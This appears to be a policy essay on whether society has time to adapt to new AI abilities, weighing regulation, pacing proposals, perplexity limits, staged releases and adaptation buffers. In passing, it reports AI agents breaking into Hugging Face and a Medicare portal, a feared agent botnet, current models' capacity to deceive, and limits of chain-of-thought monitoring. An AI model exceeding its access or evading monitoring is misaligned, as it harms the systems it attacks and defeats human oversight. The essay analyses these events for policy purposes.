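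In the United States, New York's law on frontier developers takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Australia announced its own plans on 10 November 2026 and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Frontier developers that operate there would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose penalties. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has published no draft bill, no start date and no threshold for which companies the rules would cover.

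A duty to report rapidly would have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia, but not the 54 days before the company found the breach, unless the law also made developers monitor their agents more closely. A company might even monitor them less closely if what it finds could lead to a penalty. The review behind the plan recommends exploring protections for companies that report, but Piper Alderman points out that the announcement leaves out limits on how the government could use what they disclose.

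Current law had little effect in this case. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story copied by the aggregator Head Topics, the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review suggests a new offence of failing to prevent such behaviour by a model.

### One ability, from discovery to regulation

Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is a useful test of whether these responses are fast enough. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 4 months overall, and by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the cyber lag held for Mythos Preview, open models would have matched its skill between August and November 2026.

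Defenders may have longer than that. Mythos Preview was ahead of Epoch AI's trend for writing exploits, which would not have reached its level until November 2026. If open models follow that trend 4 to 7 months behind, they will match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

| Date | Months after the announcement of 7 April 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2026 | half a month | A maintainer patches a flaw reported on the first day, at the average speed Anthropic gave in May |
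| 6 July 2026 | 3 | The usual 90-day limit for that flaw runs out |
| August 2026 | 4 | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
| August–November 2026 | 4–7 | Open models match Mythos Preview, if the usual lag on cyber tasks holds |
| 2 November 2026 | 7 | Maintainers have patched 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported |
| January 2027 | 9 | New York's law takes effect |
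| March–June 2027 | 11–14 | Open models match Mythos Preview, if they follow the older trend in writing exploits |
| During 2027 | 9 or more | Australia plans to introduce its bill |
| December 2027 | 20 | The first postponed EU duties for high-risk uses apply |
| 2028 | 21 or more | Illinois audits begin |
| August 2028 | 28 | The remaining EU duties for high-risk uses apply |

On either estimate, a company that patches its own software in two weeks has ample time, but many open-source projects are too slow. At most 39% of the flaws reported by late May had a known patch more than five months later, when even the longer cyber lag had almost passed. On the second estimate, maintainers have until sometime between March and June, but at their recent pace they would release only about 400 to 700 more patches between early November and then. That would leave most of the existing reports open,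 although some of those are false alarms that need no patch.

The table also makes defenders look faster than they are, because it gives the date a maintainer releases a patch, not the date a hospital installs it. A published patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from two and a half years to about 10 hours. His government's advice in May described a fall from days to hours. The starting points differ so much that they probably measure different things, but on either account an organisation that installs updates once a month is too slow.

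Only the EU's powers and New York's law begin before June 2027. Both apply to developers, so they may delay the spread of an ability or make a company report it sooner, but they don't give volunteer maintainers more time. Money for maintainers could arrive much faster than a new law. So far it has come largely from the companies whose models find the flaws, and much of it is credits to run those models. The credits can help maintainers write patches, but a person still has to approve each one.

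## Whether releases should wait for society

Developers could hold their models back until institutions are ready for the new abilities, but a hospital or a bank may be unable to prepare for a technology it has never seen in use. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission on motor cars thought the most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people know the harm, companies, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

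Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct, so that they can act once the harm becomes clear, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. By that standard, a model on a company's own computers is much better than an open-weight one, because the company can withdraw it quickly. Language models make the dilemma worse in one respect, because the builders of the first cars knew how fast they could go, whereas a developer may learn only from its users what its own model can do.

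### Who says society is unprepared

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is "concerned no one is prepared" for what will follow if machine intelligence keeps rising this fast. He writes this in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), excerpted in the forum post *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones. He promises that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but thinks broader measures are necessary.

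Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similar doubts. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he finds it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are ready for the power AI will give them. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

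Both men know more than outsiders about upcoming models, but they have no special knowledge of hospitals or legislatures. "No one" is too strong for the past year, since Mozilla, for example, had the staff to fix its browser quickly. But Pachocki is talking about later models, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that they are ready for abilities he himself can't name.

### Slowing the frontier

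In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Training would continue under the pacing he proposes, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

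Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do have these faults, and he believes "an extra year or two" of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for slowing down now, but it is mainly about giving engineers time. He also wants more time for public deliberation.

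Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

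The speed limit would be a waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a new model with the help of its previous one. A 14-day wait makes that cycle 12% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If AI later shortens the cycle to 10 days, a 14-day wait would make it 2.4 times as long, and a 90-day wait would make it 10 times as long. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI is greatly speeding up its own development, which is the situation Amodei fears, while the 14-day version slows Anthropic little today.

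Slowing the frontier doesn't necessarily give other people more warning. If everyone slows down, an ability both appears and spreads later, which helps people whose preparations don't depend on knowing what the ability will be. If only the leading companies slow down, the ability appears at the frontier later but still becomes widely available on the same date, so other people have less warning. In practice, followers depend partly on the leaders, and some train on the leaders' outputs, a method called distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger measures against unauthorised distillation and model theft, which would help preserve the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its spread.

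### Common limits

Pachocki made a more specific proposal in an essay OpenAI published on 22 November. Developers would promise not to build models beyond a certain level, measured by perplexity and other tests, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. They would agree in advance on what counts as better. His example of an improvement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The Free Press Journal reports that he expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models improve. He thinks AI will help with safety research too, but probably not enough to match the speed-up in pretraining that could come as soon as 2027.

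Others had already proposed similar limits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability, with an international agency to inspect them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", under which developers delay release or development if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to keep consumers from easily getting that help.

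An if-then commitment covers only abilities that somebody has thought of. A limit on perplexity suits unpredicted abilities much better, because it would stop a developer even if nobody knew what the next model could do. But it might also delay a harmless model, and a hospital could not use it to work out what to prepare for.

Perplexity is hard to compare across companies that use different tokenizers, and it has other problems as a measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. He adds that a limit on pretraining would not restrict post-training, and that researchers could keep finding better methods while they waited and then use them all at once. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining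 alone is not enough. He would stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

A developer might also stay above the limit by accident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its loss is 0.50. Another answers 90% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its loss is 0.69, because when it is wrong, it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.1%. A rule based on loss alone would treat the second model as the weaker one.

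Stein-Perlman would rather limit companies' compute or make them wait before deploying models. But Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute cap would not account for those gains until someone lowered it, whereas perplexity would reflect the ones that improve pretraining. Perplexity therefore seems useful as one of several measures, which is how Pachocki proposes to use it.

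The bigger weakness is that nobody has said where the limit would be. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, extended the proposal to the question of how far, if at all, AI should surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. They argue that even a system that does what people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

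Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the OpenAI essay names no one to check whether companies keep to the limits and sets no penalty for breaking them. OpenAI would rely on an agreement among companies, while Amodei wants a law letting public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release.

### Rivals and motives

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

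Governments have been hostile to the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown: "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The politics may change in the United States, where Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* expects a clash between Trump, who opposes broad restrictions, and the Democrats who won the midterm elections.

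Amodei replies that democracies have room for some caution if they also keep advanced chips from China. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic has imposed on its next pretraining run, could then use up 12% to 23% of that lead. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Amodei should answer, because diplomacy might make such a pause feasible, and it would still be wrong if it were undesirable.

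The other common objection is that the companies have something to gain. In a post quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office". He argues that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules to keep others out, and that Amodei, who talks at length about aligning AI, never discusses aligning the officials who would regulate it.

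Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical for a different reason. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the six-week delay eleven days later. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when the new safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including two models on 9 November. Zvi quotes its prospectus, which states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

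That sentence is awkward for Anthropic, but the prospectus also supports part of its story. In it, the company disclosed on 26 October that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models as well. A motive to exaggerate justifies asking for proof, but it doesn't make the argument for slowing down wrong.

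Embedded evaluators are supposed to supply the proof. Zvi says the companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. Even if evaluators had full access, the companies would still decide how much risk is acceptable. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough", and that governments, academics and civil society should set the thresholds.

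### Releasing in steps

OpenAI has long argued instead for what it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual series of releases gives people and institutions time to see what AI does, adjust to it and regulate it. If a company kept everything secret until it had a very powerful system, society would have to do all of this at once. In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described very advanced AI as one point in a series of improving systems, each of which helps people prepare for the next.

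OpenAI's first well-known staged release was GPT-2, in 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce false news and spam, so in February it released only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, university researchers studied how convincing people found the model's text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

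GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, and releasing it in stages gave researchers a few useful months to study it. But in August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, two recent graduates released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A company that releases a model in stages can delay public access only until someone else releases a similar one.

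The approach also works only if society can recover from the mistakes it learns from. People can learn from a bad batch of spam, but if a release helped someone start an epidemic, the lesson would come too late. Open-weight models are a particular problem because the last stage, publishing the weights, can't be reversed. OpenAI's supporters can reply that a staged release begins with users who are unlikely to do such harm, and that the company can stop before the next stage. Altman's 2023 essay also allowed for a change of policy if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. That reply is persuasive if the early users discover the dangerous ability, but earlier discoveries showed that a small group may not think to look for it.

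ChatGPT was already nearly four years old when Pachocki wrote that no one was prepared. Through frequent releases over that time, millions of people learned how to use a chatbot, and many of them learned that it makes mistakes, but the releases did not lead hospitals to install updates quickly.

### Building defences before an ability spreads

Helen Toner thinks that people worried about misuse should put less effort into restricting AI forever and more into using the adaptation buffer, the time before an ability becomes widely available. She distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed ability. A government can plausibly keep track of the few computing clusters large enough to train the best models. But controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, will get harder as the cost of that ability falls. Toner compares this to a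 world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by monitoring enrichment plants, but would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of new abilities for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting which dangerous abilities are coming. Society could use the time to help operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, or to stockpile protective equipment and improve detection of disease outbreaks. She says she isn't an expert in these fields and offers the examples only as a sketch.

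Bernardi and colleagues make a similar case. They define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that restricting developers becomes less practical as their number grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Defences that work after an ability has spread don't need every developer to cooperate.

But the buffer may be too short for society to build much. Open models now follow closed ones by months, while a new hospital computer system can take years. Toner also worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. There may then be no buffer, because people would already have the weights and need only the instructions. The gains from better harnesses and larger computing budgets make this worry realistic.

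The best approach is to start preparing before anyone knows which ability is coming. Backups and fast software updates help against many kinds of attack, and a stockpile of masks is useful in an epidemic whether or not AI contributed to it. Toner accepts that this may still fail. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also excludes from her argument the danger of an AI system escaping human control, since people have much less experience of adapting to that.

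### Trusting slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has more time than most of these arguments assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI methods advance faster than people can build useful products from them, and that organisations take longer still to change how they work to use those products. Factory owners took decades to get large gains from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with the slowest adoption where mistakes are most dangerous. They therefore see little need to hold back development, and want policy to focus on resilience.

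They don't dismiss misuse but doubt that the model is the best place to prevent it. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender wants to advertise shoes or steal a password. An email filter can use information about the sender and the links, so it has a better chance of stopping the theft.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise argues that drastic measures are too burdensome. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce the limits to some extent only because the weapons need enriched uranium.

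The electric motor is a poor comparison for an attack, however. A factory owner had to persuade a whole workforce to change, but a criminal needs only one working copy of a model and a target that hasn't adapted. OpenAI's agents didn't need any customers to adopt them before they broke into Hugging Face. Slow adoption may even increase the danger if defenders are slow to adopt the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an AI able to attack won't necessarily succeed, and that defenders use AI too. They recommend ordinary precautions for agents, such as limited access and good monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face fits both points. Staff there and their own AI agents stopped it, and OpenAI's staff had seen enough warning signs to stop it earlier. But OpenAI had more reason than almost any other company to take such precautions, and its precautions still failed. The trial in which AI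 gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory is better evidence for the normal-technology view, at least for biology and for models from 2025.

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with the forecasters behind AI 2027, who expect much faster change. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology while it fell well short of people's general abilities, but that a much stronger AI would not be one if it arrived soon. They also agreed that companies should be more transparent and that governments should watch for AI research suddenly speeding up in secret. METR's findings at Anthropic make this monitoring more important than it seemed then.

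### Preparing for many challenges at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that most discussions of preparing for AI cover too few of the possible challenges. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. New weapons could arrive at about the same time as disputes over whether AI systems deserve rights, and AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Human institutions wouldn't speed up to match. At ten times the speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

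MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many of these problems can wait, since more capable AI could help to solve them later, but they argue that some opportunities will close before that help arrives. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share power while none of them knows which will be ahead.

A small ministry still can't write a plan for every possible challenge, and would probably waste money trying. The argument works better for preparations that help with several challenges, such as hiring officials who understand AI or deciding in advance who can act in an emergency. The argument also depends on very fast progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, though some of these preparations would be worthwhile even if progress were slower.

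### How long is the buffer?

Toner counts the buffer in months or a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor count it in decades. Both could be right, because they are timing different things. A hospital may take twenty years to reorganise its work around AI, but it has to be ready for an attack as soon as one criminal can get a capable model.

Surveys of how people use AI at work are the best evidence for the longer period. For the shorter one, somebody needs to record when an open model first does what only a closed model could do before. AISI could give The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, to each new open-weight model and publish the date when one first completes it. Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026, and estimates of when open models would match its skill at exploits range from August 2026 to June 2027. The published date would show which estimates were too long, though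 the buffer for biology could be quite different.

A public body can also have no buffer. OpenAI's internal agent got into the Medicare portal 83 days before the agency learned of it, and the time open models took to catch up would have made no difference.

### Does withholding a model reduce the risk?

Amodei's pacing plan and Toner's short delays both assume that holding something back makes people safer. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but not the dangers of using a powerful model inside the company, which already worry employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

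There is evidence both for and against delaying releases. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and its partners used the time to find thousands of flaws. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei has said Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June. But OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping it from customers did nothing to protect Hugging Face.

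Delaying training is different, because the dangerous model doesn't yet exist. Anthropic says its delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is encouraging, but the number means little unless we know how many were serious. Embedded evaluators could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many incidents involve internal models and how many involve released ones, along with how much each group was used. A raw count would be misleading, since a company may monitor its own agents much more closely than its customers' agents.

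### Do institutions learn more from releases or from warnings?

OpenAI's case for releasing in steps depends on people learning from use, and there is some evidence that they do. Few governments did much about language models when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but the United Kingdom held an international AI safety summit less than a year after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was also a better model and had far more users, so the summit doesn't show that governments would have ignored a good enough warning.

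American officials acted on the warning about Mythos Preview, passing it on to five major banks when very few people could use the model. In Australia, a general warning in May didn't prevent the Medicare breach a month later, and the government proposed a new regulator only after the breach became public. The warnings that led to quick repairs gave particular people something to do. Mozilla, for example, had a list of flaws in its own browser, while the Australian agencies had only general advice.

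One could test this by giving some organisations a general alert and others a report on their own systems, then comparing how quickly the two groups fix the same kinds of flaw. The trial would be fairly cheap, and if none of the flaws was urgent, the first group could get their reports a few weeks later.

Even a very specific warning can cover only abilities the developer has found. American officials could brief the banks only because Anthropic had found in testing that Mythos Preview was skilled at attacking software. A developer needs many users with different interests to find abilities that nobody is testing for, and this is the best remaining argument for releasing in steps. The first partners who received Mythos Preview were mostly technology and security companies, so they were well placed to find flaws in software but not to notice much else.
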